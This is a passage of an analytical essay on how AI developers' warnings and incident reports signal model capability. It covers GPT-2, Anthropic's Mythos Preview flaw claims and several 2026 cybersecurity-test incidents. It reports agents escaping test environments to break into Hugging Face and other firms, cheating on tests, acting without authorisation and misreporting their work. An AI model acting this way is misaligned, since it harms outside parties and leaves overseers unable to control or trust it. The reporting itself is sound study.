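The claim about danger is harder to settle. The people who replicated GPT-2 did so on their own initiative, but OpenAI chose most of the people who studied its misuse. It shared the larger models with four research institutions after what Solaiman and colleagues call "extensive negotiation" over a legal agreement. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) warns that auditors in such arrangements may fear losing their access if they publish unflattering results, and proposes that a neutral board decide who gets early access. OpenAI's partners don't seem to have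 held back, since some of their results supported the warning and others made it look less urgent.

Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing and found that it could produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found news stories written by different versions of the model. According to OpenAI, the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the 355-million-parameter version 6.07. The small gap between the two largest versions made OpenAI more willing to release the full one. It also means that by August, OpenAI had already released a model with most of the ability to deceive readers that it had warned about in February.

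These experiments tested whether people *could* misuse GPT-2. In November, OpenAI wrote that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Solaiman and colleagues had watched websites and forums with a history of disinformation and hate campaigns. They found some talk of misusing the model and a few explicit plans, but no sign that the people involved had the skill to carry them out. They attributed the talk to the media attention that followed the launch, and it had declined by the middle of May, so the warning itself may have given some people the idea.

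This is fairly good evidence that amateurs weren't misusing GPT-2 on a large scale. It is much weaker evidence about governments and organised criminals, whose activities Solaiman and colleagues admit they could hardly observe. OpenAI also published the finding on the day it released the full model, so the finding covers a period when most people could use only the smaller versions or the students' copy. If a company warns of a danger, takes precautions and then sees no harm, either the precautions worked or there was never much danger. What happened in 2019 fits both explanations, though many people now remember GPT-2 as a false alarm.

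It is also hard to say what would have refuted the warning. OpenAI said that people could use such models to deceive others, and a year without such deception doesn't disprove that. OpenAI made no prediction that would have been easy to check, such as that spam would double within six months of the release.

### Thousands of secret flaws

Anthropic's warning about Mythos Preview was much more specific. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could use), including some in every major operating system and web browser. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave technical results in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. In one test, the model turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks 181 times, while Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus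 4.6, had done so twice in several hundred attempts. The oldest flaw Mythos Preview found was a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

Each of those thousands of flaws is in a program whose maintainer can say whether the flaw is real, so outsiders could in principle check the claim one flaw at a time. But more than 99 percent of the flaws had not yet been fixed, and describing them publicly would have helped criminals. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that this made some of their claims difficult to verify.

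Anthropic kept several of its findings secret but published cryptographic hashes of the documents describing them. It promised to publish the documents later. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a document. Changing one letter of the document gives a completely different string, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the document. Once Anthropic publishes a document, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the document has not changed since April. Until then, the hash is not evidence that the software flaw is real, because a report of an imaginary flaw would have a hash too. Anthropic's deadline is 135 days after it tells the software's owner about the flaw, not 135 days after the announcement, so reporting a flaw late also delays the check.

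Anthropic shared the model through Project Glasswing, which began with eleven other companies and foundations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also received access, and the Cloud Security Alliance reports that Anthropic later added about 150 more in over 15 countries. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model. On 6 October it replaced the arrangement with three levels of access to its strongest models. Security professionals can apply for these, but Anthropic still decides who qualifies.

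These partners are competent to judge the warning, but they also have a stake in it. They get early access to a useful tool, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to it through their cloud services. But a company gains little prestige by announcing that its own products had many security flaws. According to Anthropic's May update, also titled *Project Glasswing*, Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Most partners had each found hundreds of serious flaws. The total was more than ten thousand, but Anthropic is the only public source for that figure.

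### The British tests

The closest thing to an independent examination came from the British government's AI Security Institute, which published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* in April. It reported two kinds of test. In the simpler kind, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 percent of its attempts at expert level, where no model had succeeded before April 2025. But on an easier set of these tasks, its score was close to those of GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, according to UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It’s Hyped Up to Be?*

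The harder test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network that the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. It failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which concerns industrial equipment.

In May the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that it completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, and did better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. With only ten attempts, chance could explain the newer version's better result on The Last Ones. If the two versions of Mythos were equally good at it and completed it nine times between them, the newer one would still have six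 or more of those successes almost one time in five. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely.

The simulated networks in the institute's tests had no defenders watching them, and models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but couldn't say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

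Anthropic had to give the institute access, since the model wasn't on sale, but the institute designed the tests and published the limitations along with the successes. The tests could also have clearly refuted Anthropic's claim of a leap in ability, if Mythos Preview had got no further through the 32 steps than Opus 4.6 did. Cal Newport suggested in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* that the model might be little more than Opus 4.6 adjusted to score well on a handful of benchmarks. The result on The Last Ones counts against that view, though the large improvement was in long attacks, not every kind of hacking.

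The tests largely supported Anthropic's warning about its own model, but they also made the company look less exceptional, because within weeks the warning was partly true of a competitor's model. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that in February 2026 the institute estimated that AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well ahead of that trend.

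The institute measured how well the model attacks a system, but it did not test the claim that the model had found thousands of unknown flaws in the world's software.

### Could cheaper models do the same?

Anthropic had published the details of a few flaws that the software's owners had already fixed, which allowed another kind of check. Stanislav Fort works for AISLE, which sells its own AI system for finding flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he reports showing the same flaws to small, cheap models that anyone can download, and says they "recovered much of the same analysis". The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* covered this and a second study with similar results.

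However, the test was much easier than the one Mythos Preview had faced. *Are Mythos’ Cyber Capabilities Overstated?* explains that Fort gave the small models the relevant pieces of code, with context and hints. Mythos Preview had started from whole programs.

Commenters on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* made the same objection, and one pointed out a further problem. By their count, the small models recognised the flaw in 18 out of 18 cases, but in 12 out of 18 they also reported a flaw where there was none. Suppose a program has 1,000 files, of which 10 contain a serious flaw. A model that flagged all 10, along with two thirds of the 990 sound files, would flag 670. A programmer would have to examine 67 files for every real flaw, only a third fewer than if they read the entire program.

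Fort's result shows that recognising these particular flaws didn't require Mythos Preview, but not that a small model would have found them unaided. It also provides no evidence about the thousands of flaws that Anthropic kept secret.

### The missing false-positive rates

Critics wanted the same kind of figure for Mythos Preview. Schneier and Lie (2026), in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, called the announcement "a highlight reel of spectacular successes" and noted that outsiders could not tell how often the model had flagged sound code. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, criticized Anthropic for giving no false-positive rates and no comparison with existing automated tools. She added that by refusing even a limited release for independent evaluation, the company served its "safety first" image while preventing experts from validating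 its claims. In *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, Davi Ottenheimer searched the model's system card and found no count of unknown vulnerabilities, since the claim of "thousands" appeared only in the launch announcements.

Anthropic had given part of an answer in April. Carlini and colleagues wrote that they had not yet found a false positive in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, because an automatic tool could confirm whether each suspected flaw made the program misuse its memory. That check covers only flaws such a tool can detect. Carlini and colleagues also reported that human experts had reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89 percent of them. Schneier and Lie observed that this is not a false-positive rate. A model could rate the severity of real flaws accurately and still report many that do not exist.

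In May, Anthropic published a figure closer to the missing one. Mythos Preview had reported 23,019 flaws in over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read, and had rated 6,202 of them as high or critical. Six outside security firms, and occasionally Anthropic itself, assessed 1,752 of these and found that 90.6 percent were real, so about one in eleven was a false alarm. That is a very good result if it holds for the rest. But it covers only reports that the model rated as serious, after a second run of the model had screened out weaker findings, whereas Schneier and Lie were asking about the unfiltered output.

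The severity ratings held up less well. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined Anthropic's public ledger of flaws about five months after the launch. The ledger gives the model's ratings and, for some findings, ratings by the software's maintainers, the people who look after and repair it.

| Who checked | What they checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
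| Contractors working for Anthropic, April | 198 reports | Same severity as the model's rating in 89% |
| Six security firms and sometimes Anthropic, May | 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical | 62.4% confirmed as high or critical |
| Software maintainers, after about five months | Findings in the ledger with both ratings | Model rated 91.5% high or critical, maintainers 51.3% |

The May standard was looser than April's exact agreement, since a flaw downgraded from critical to high still counted as confirmed, yet fewer findings met it. Even with false alarms excluded, the firms confirmed only 69 percent of the findings as serious. The maintainers, who depend least on Anthropic, were the least impressed. The three samples differ, and maintainers may play down flaws in their own programs, but they also know best whether an attacker could reach the faulty code. Readers of the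 April announcement who assumed that nearly all the "serious" flaws were serious probably greatly overestimated the number.

The claim that there were thousands of them had better support. By May the firms had confirmed 1,094 serious flaws, and Anthropic estimated that the total in open-source code would reach nearly 3,900 if the remaining findings were confirmed at the same rate. That estimate assumes the firms had checked a typical sample, but they may not have, because Anthropic had said in April that it sent the most severe findings for checking first.

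### What the maintainers found

The best-known outside verdict came from Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a program that a vast number of devices use to transfer data. In *Mythos Finds a Curl Vulnerability* (2026), he stressed that Mythos had found one vulnerability, "as in singular", and called Anthropic's announcement "an amazingly successful marketing stunt". Garrity recounts that of the five findings Mythos reported in curl, three were false alarms, one was a bug that did not affect security, and one was a real vulnerability.

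If nine in ten findings were real in every project, fewer than one project in a hundred would have three or more false alarms out of five. Curl's result may mean that the rate varies a lot between programs, or that its findings had not gone through the same screening. It could also be chance, since Anthropic scanned over 1,000 projects and a maintainer with an odd result is more likely to write about it than one with an ordinary result. Curl is also unusually hard to find flaws in. In his *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), Stenberg describes a team that adds checks and tests whenever it reads about a security disaster elsewhere. The discovery of only one vulnerability may therefore reflect the quality of curl's code rather than a weakness in Mythos Preview.

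Stenberg could check his own code instead of relying on Anthropic's opinion. Every maintainer who receives a report can do the same, which makes maintainers the most independent judges of the model, but they are also very busy. Openwall (2026) copied the figures from Anthropic's dashboard on 22 May, when the company had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects and knew of only 97 fixes. Anthropic explained that most maintainers still had time left under the usual 90-day limit, that it had probably missed some fixes, and that many maintainers were overloaded. Some had asked it to report flaws more slowly.

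By the time Garrity looked, Anthropic claimed 26,153 findings. Only 2,736 had entered the ledger.

| Status in the ledger | Findings |
|---|---|
| Reported to the maintainer, not confirmed as fixed | 2,096 |
| Withdrawn | 245 |
| Fixed | 202 |
| Not yet reported | 191 |
| Duplicate | 2 |

Garrity, who works for a security company, questions Anthropic's claim that 91.4 percent of its findings are real because withdrawals outnumber repairs. The comparison is a little unfair, since a maintainer can reject a bad report in an hour but may need weeks to repair a real flaw. Withdrawn findings make up 9 percent of the ledger, which seems roughly consistent with Anthropic's figure. However, people had already checked many of these findings before Anthropic reported them, so any errors found later add to those it had already counted. The outcomes of the 2,096 unresolved reports will be much stronger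 evidence.

Garrity also found that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 repaired flaws, more than twice as many as its own ledger. He still considers tools like Claude very useful for finding flaws, but he objects that the published data are inconsistent and cover only a small part of what Anthropic claims.

The warning about Mythos Preview led to a great deal of checking. Outsiders quickly confirmed that the model could attack simulated networks, but they needed months to examine even a tenth of the flaws that had first frightened people.

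### Did the corrections reach anyone?

A refutation protects the public only if it reaches the people who heard the warning. In February 2019, GPT-2's first audience heard that OpenAI considered the model too dangerous to release. The students' replication came six months later and the full model nine months later, but most of that audience doesn't follow such news.

The first checks of Mythos Preview came much sooner, but they reached different conclusions, and each side could cite the ones that supported it. A reader of The Decoder could read in one headline that the myth had crumbled and in another that the model had cleared every British test. Fort's study became popular with sceptics, including Bruce Schneier, Gary Marcus and Newport, even though the hints he gave the small models limit what it proves. A corrected false-positive rate is less exciting than either headline, and Garrity's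 comparison of severity ratings, probably the most useful correction to the April announcement, appeared on a security company's blog about five months later.

Schneier later wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that many news outlets had repeated Anthropic's claims uncritically, making it "common wisdom" that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. He says this is simply untrue. That goes further than the evidence, given what Mozilla found with the two models, but he may well be right about the press. Nobody seems to have measured how many people who heard the claims in April also heard about the later checks.

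If investors decide within weeks but results take a year to accumulate, a company that exaggerates can gain most of the benefit before anyone can prove it wrong. A bad result would then damage only the credibility of its next warning. Schneier and Lie therefore call for independent audits, funded access for academic researchers and a legal duty to publish overall figures, including the failures. Anthropic itself has suggested that an independent body might eventually take over projects like Glasswing. Such a body would help most if it could publish error rates alongside the announcement, while people are still deciding whether to believe it.

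### Warnings that nobody can check

No test of a current model can refute a warning of extinction. If today's models fail at some dangerous task, the person giving the warning can reply that the next ones will succeed.

Outsiders learn little about a warning of extinction by waiting, partly because nobody would be left to check it if it came true. Survival would not settle the matter either. Suppose one researcher puts the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at 10 percent, and another puts it at 0.1 percent. The first then gives survival a 90 percent chance and the second 99.9 percent. If everyone is still alive after ten years, the probability rule for signals lowers the odds that the first was right and the second wrong by only about a tenth. A company that had profited from the first forecast would have had the money for a decade, and its forecaster could still reasonably say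 that 10 percent was never a prediction that everyone would die.

People have to make decisions about risks they can't test in advance. A forecaster can make a warning about such a risk somewhat easier to test by saying which abilities a catastrophe would require and when models should acquire them. If models didn't acquire those abilities on time, the warning would start to look wrong long before the forecast period ended.

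A developer can also give both kinds of warning at once, and people may then mistake evidence for one as evidence for the other. The British tests confirm that Mythos Preview could take over a small simulated network with nobody defending it. Someone who hears only that government experts have confirmed Anthropic's warning might think they also confirmed what its researchers say about extinction, which the tests didn't examine.

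## What if the finding looks like a malfunction?

Outsiders can confirm that a model did something harmful and still disagree about whether this shows that the model is powerful or just that it doesn't work properly.

The investor who heard that a model had broken into a bank raised her belief that it was strong from 30 to 72 percent, because few weak models could do this. Suppose the developer reports instead that the model deleted a customer's files without permission. She expects this of 60 percent of strong models and 50 percent of weak ones, since a weak model can easily delete files by misreading an instruction. Bayes' rule then gives

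$$P(\text{strong}\mid\text{finding})=\frac{0.30\times0.6}{0.30\times0.6+0.70\times0.5}=0.34$$

Her belief hardly moves, even if the customer lost as much as the bank did.

### A stronger model can be worth less

The same event can show that a model is skilled and that it is unreliable. Imagine a company that wants an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, for its software department. The buyer thinks a certain agent could do 10 units of work a day and that 90 percent of it would be usable, so she values the agent at 9.0 units. Then she reads that during a test it got past several security barriers to finish a task in a way that nobody had authorised. She now thinks it could do 14 units a day, but that her staff could use only 60 percent of them:

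$$10\times0.9=9.0\qquad\qquad14\times0.6=8.4$$

The agent impresses her more than before, but she would pay less for it. At a usable share of 0.6, it would have to do more than 15 units a day to be worth more to her than before the news.

The example assumes that bad work earns nothing but does no harm. If each bad unit instead costs her half as much as a good one earns, the agent's value falls from 8.5 to 5.6. An agent that breaks into another company's computers could cost her far more than that.

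An investor might read the same report and want to put in more money. If she expects the developer to bring the usable share back to 0.9 within a year, she will expect the agent to be worth 12.6 units a day by then. An alarming incident could therefore attract investors while it puts off customers, as long as the investors believe the developer can fix the fault.

### Skill and misjudgement at Hugging Face

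In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had switched off some of the usual safeguards and prompted the models to attempt advanced attacks. It had meant to keep them in an isolated environment, but agents running on these models reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's servers to look for material that would help them cheat on the test.

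Two outside organisations, the AI evaluator METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research, investigated what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, and about 700 joined the attack. The agents also found and used software flaws that the software's makers didn't know about. Few weak models could do this, so the incident is good evidence that the models were strong.

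The finding is also good evidence of poor judgement. In August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reported that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks before the incident. These 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board. Most agents already had the right answer by cheating, but they wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained it, so many of them kept attacking. Their long and ingenious effort to break into another company did not improve their scores.

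A buyer would learn less about OpenAI's products from this than the headlines suggested. Greenblatt estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, accounted for roughly 5 percent of the activity. The rest came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

### Three accounts of one break-in

In its July statement, OpenAI emphasized the models' skill. It called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident, involving state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and said it was sharing early findings partly to show people what models could now do. It also described the models as "hyperfocused" on the test, which makes overstepping sound like too much diligence, a trait an employer might like.

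By late August OpenAI was much more critical of itself, calling the agents' actions misaligned and admitting that an internal team had seen some of the warning signs in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with the missed signs, while CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reported the company's conclusion that alignment had failed as much as security had. Yet in the same post OpenAI described its models as "powerful, persistent, and collaborative", claiming a great deal of capability while admitting a serious failure.

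METR and Redwood mainly described what the agents did and why. Their agreement with OpenAI didn't cover how well the company's safeguards worked, so their findings can't show whether it had been careless. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence, nevertheless called the incident "a major warning shot".

Critics focused on OpenAI's carelessness. The AI Now Institute reports that Heidy Khlaaf told an interviewer that OpenAI had neglected basic engineering, and that talk of rogue models let the company escape responsibility while presenting the models as "extremely powerful and unstoppable". In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins calls the July statement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". Heather Ceylan, who runs information security at the software company Box, says in the same article that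 OpenAI got to show off a frightening capability while presenting itself as responsible. Newport blames the unpredictability of language models and OpenAI's "sloppiness", and sees no surprising new ability, since the test was meant to make the models hack.

The critics are probably right that OpenAI could have prevented the break-in. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face, and that running the models with the instructions and software its customers get can make such behaviour over 100 times rarer. But this is evidence about OpenAI's precautions, not about the models' skill. A weak model in the same badly guarded environment would have stayed in it, or got out and then failed to break into anything. Newport's point that hacking was the whole purpose of the test explains why the agents tried, but not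 why they succeeded against a company that was outside the test and defending itself.

Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* took the incident as a sign of how hard powerful AI is to contain, though some of that difficulty came from weaknesses in the containment itself.

The suspicion that OpenAI staged or timed the event as marketing is weaker. Alderson points out in *The first known runaway AI agent* that Hugging Face disclosed the attack five days before OpenAI did. According to Straight Arrow, Hugging Face had already described it as the work of an autonomous AI system from start to finish, without knowing whose system it was. So although OpenAI chose the words "state-of-the-art", it didn't choose the occasion, and part of the capability signal came from a victim with no reason to flatter it.

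### When the test was at fault

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July, Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had broken into three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. But because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests, the models were online, and they treated real companies as part of the exercise.

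Anthropic called this "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", which moves most of the blame from the model to the test. It also leaves little evidence of the model's capability, because Claude had gone through an open path instead of breaking out. Anthropic stressed that Claude had then used only "basic techniques", which weaker models could presumably use too. The buyer's two estimates therefore stay roughly at 10 and 0.9.

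Readers may have drawn a different conclusion, because the headline *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) contradicts Anthropic's account. A model that breaks out of a cage sounds much stronger than one that walks through an open door, so in this case the press added the signal of strength.

In September, Anthropic retracted its explanation. It added a fourth incident and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they said. It had also rerun the models from various points in the incidents, changing the evidence they saw. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded harmful software that 15 real systems then installed. When Anthropic made it clearer that this was not a simulation, the model acknowledged more often that it might do real harm, but it usually continued. It stopped only when the evidence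 was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to "biased reasoning", a tendency to explain away signs that the targets were real, and to "recklessness".

This is close to the worst combination for a company that wants to sell models. The techniques are still basic, so the buyer has no reason to raise her estimate of 10, but she now has good reason to lower the usable share. If that share falls from 0.9 to 0.7, the model's value falls from 9.0 to 7.0. This makes the September account hard to explain as product advertising, although Anthropic also used it to support its call for slower development, and candour may improve the company's reputation.

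Anthropic also built a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident and ran newer models through it. Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is unsure how well the simulation predicts real behaviour. But if the newer models are at least as capable as Mythos 5, anyone who treats recklessness as a sign of power would wrongly rank Mythos 5 as the most powerful of the three.

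Meta and Google had similar incidents with the same testing firm. Meta blamed a misconfiguration that had given its model internet access (The Star, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). It also denied that the model had escaped from a secure environment or carried out a sophisticated attack (Reuters, *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known autonomous breakout by Google's AI*, 2026). Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, called Meta's statement "very brief and vague" and explained that the models had been told to hack something and hit real companies instead of test targets.

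Two days after the disclosure, the US senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that misconfigurations were unacceptable when the stakes were so high. Although the test had been blamed, she still took Meta's incident as an example of the "offensive cyber capability" that experts had warned about, perhaps because she grouped it with the one at Hugging Face, where the models had needed far more skill. She did ask Meta whether the design of the test had encouraged the attack.

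In May, Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test, using login details it had guessed or found online. Heather Adkins, a security executive at Google, said the model mistook the companies for part of the test and stopped in each case. The public learned of this only in September, from the *Wall Street Journal*. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports Google's explanation that the model had not acted against its training and that no announcement was necessary. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) agreed that the details pointed to human error.

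Google's silence suggests that AI companies don't regard every such breach as free publicity. The silence makes more sense if Google expected a story about guessed passwords to embarrass it without impressing anyone.

A misconfiguration can explain how the model came to be online, but not what it did there. In July, Anthropic used the faulty test to excuse most of the model's conduct as well, and it had to correct itself six weeks later. Meta's and Google's accounts rely on the same kind of excuse.

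### The model that didn't meet the bar

On 28 September, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Internal tests had found the model better than its predecessor at complex tasks but worse at staying within limits set by users, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. It sometimes carried on without asking permission and did not always report accurately what it had done. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that the model did worse than the previous version on two unnamed safety evaluations.

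Here a single trait may have changed both of the buyer's estimates. OpenAI had reduced what it calls "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult. An agent that gives up less often finishes more work, but it is also more likely to continue when it should stop to ask. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described this as a trade-off. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Jain as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorisation and honest reporting.

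Anthropic had held back Claude Mythos Preview because it was too capable, whereas OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it was not good enough. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* described the issue as "not simply that Astra was more powerful". The people who thought an illegal painkiller must be strong assumed that governments restrict strong products. That inference should fail when the reason for the restriction is a defect.

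The word "deceptive" complicates this, because deceiving someone takes some skill. Gangwar (2026) used even blunter language in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. But an agent that reports running a check it never ran may be deceiving its user or may have lost track of what it did, and a fairly weak model can do either. "Its reports were often wrong" would describe the same result without impressing readers.

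The British AI Security Institute has published tests of the earlier GPT-6 Astra, not of the shelved model. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested simulated attack in 29.2 percent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent, and GPT-5.5 never did in a smaller set of tests. These figures mix ability with willingness, because a run counts only if the model both chooses to attack and succeeds. A model that always tried but usually failed could get the same score as one that rarely tried but always succeeded, and GPT-5.5's zero might reflect better behaviour or less skill.

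Other details are more informative about willingness. The institute found that GPT-6 Astra sometimes took actions it recognised were out of bounds, for instance because it considered them harmless. The institute also cautioned that OpenAI's standard safeguards were off, and that the model may have behaved differently because it suspected it was in a simulation.

### Does cheating count as success?

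GPT-5.6 Sol's measured ability depended on whether its cheating was counted as skill or as malfunction. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task the model completes half the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person would need. On 26 June, METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same way. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer.

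Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 40 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. The horizon calculated from these same ten runs depends on how the evaluator scores the cheating. If cheating counts as failure, the model has completed 30 percent of the tasks, so its horizon is below 40 hours. If the evaluator throws out the four runs, it has completed three out of six, which puts its horizon at 40 hours. If cheating counts as success, it has completed 70 percent, and its horizon is above 40 hours.

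METR's real figures differed far more than this:

| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. The upper limit of 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, is so high because discarding the cheating left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement.

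Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that 11.3 hours would put the model about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. A marketing department would print the larger figure. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* leads with the cheating and calls the performance figures barely usable, which seems the fairest way to report them.

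METR's standard method comes closest to measuring what a company that wants working software would be paying for, since a program that only looks finished is worth little. A government worried about hacking might take more interest in the cheating, because finding hidden code is a skill too. But 270 hours would be the wrong figure even for the government, because a model that steals the answer to a 270-hour task has only shown that it can do the stealing, which might take a person an afternoon.

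METR judged the model's real ability mostly from other evidence. Benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend suggested GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

METR was also somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour was open enough for people to catch. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. So the buyer can't assume that fewer reported malfunctions mean a higher usable share.

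### Which words keep the signal

Someone who reads only a company's description of an incident can ask whether that description would fit a weak model equally well. The last column of the table applies this test to the wordings used in 2026. It shows what readers would have reason to infer, which may differ from what they actually infer.

| Incident | Wording | Evidence of skill |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" | Strong, if outsiders confirm the details |
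| Hugging Face | "sloppiness" | None either way, because it describes the company |
| Claude test breaches | An open path and "basic techniques" | Very little |
| Claude test breaches | "biased reasoning" and "recklessness" | None |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | "didn't quite meet the bar" | None |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Better at complex tasks, worse at staying within limits | Some, but it also lowers the usable share |

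A description of the finding preserves the signal of capability if it includes an obstacle that a weak model could not have overcome, and removes it if it offers an explanation that would fit a weak model equally well, such as an easy target or a misread instruction. Blaming the developer does neither, but it can strengthen the signal by implying that the model needed containing, as in "OpenAI failed to contain its model."

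Calling a model "rogue" means only that it departed from its instructions, which weak models do every day. The word can still make a malfunction sound like a sign of power, probably because the machines that disobey in films are always formidable.

Critics who don't want to advertise a model can report the behavior that would worry a buyer. In the Hugging Face case, hundreds of agents spent days attacking a company that had nothing to do with their task, and their scores didn't improve as a result. Critics can report this without denying the model's skill, which would be inaccurate in this case.

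## When do audiences stop believing alarms?

People who keep reading that AI models are rogue or too dangerous to release may eventually stop being impressed. They may have noticed that earlier warnings came to nothing, which can hurt even a weather service with nothing to sell. Or they may have decided that companies use warnings to sell, in which case they may doubt a company even if its past warnings were accurate. Either reason is enough on its own.

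### How quickly trust runs out

Joel Sobel had worked out the theory of cheap talk with Vincent Crawford. His *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models a person who must decide whether to trust a sender whose motives are uncertain. Only actions can show reliability in these models, so a sender becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information.

Suppose an audience is 80 percent sure that a developer is careful, and thinks that otherwise it is an alarmist. It expects 10 percent of a careful developer's alarms to be false, and 70 percent of an alarmist's. If an alarm turns out to be false, Bayes' rule gives

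$$P(\text{careful}\mid\text{false alarm})=\frac{0.8\times0.1}{0.8\times0.1+0.2\times0.7}=0.36$$

A second false alarm reduces the probability that the developer is careful to 8 percent. True alarms restore trust more slowly than false ones destroy it, because even the alarmist is right 30 percent of the time. A false alarm divides the odds that the developer is careful by 7, while a true one triples them.

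| What the audience has seen | Confidence that the developer is careful | Chance that its next alarm is true |
|---|---|---|
| No alarms yet | 80% | 78% |
| One false alarm | 36% | 52% |
| One false alarm, then one true | 63% | 68% |
| One false alarm, then two true | 84% | 80% |
| Two false alarms | 8% | 35% |

The last column falls much less steeply than the middle one. After two false alarms, the audience is almost certain that the developer is an alarmist, but it still gives the next alarm about a one in three chance of being true. If a precaution takes little time or money, it makes sense to take it at those odds, so people can distrust a developer and still act on its alarms.

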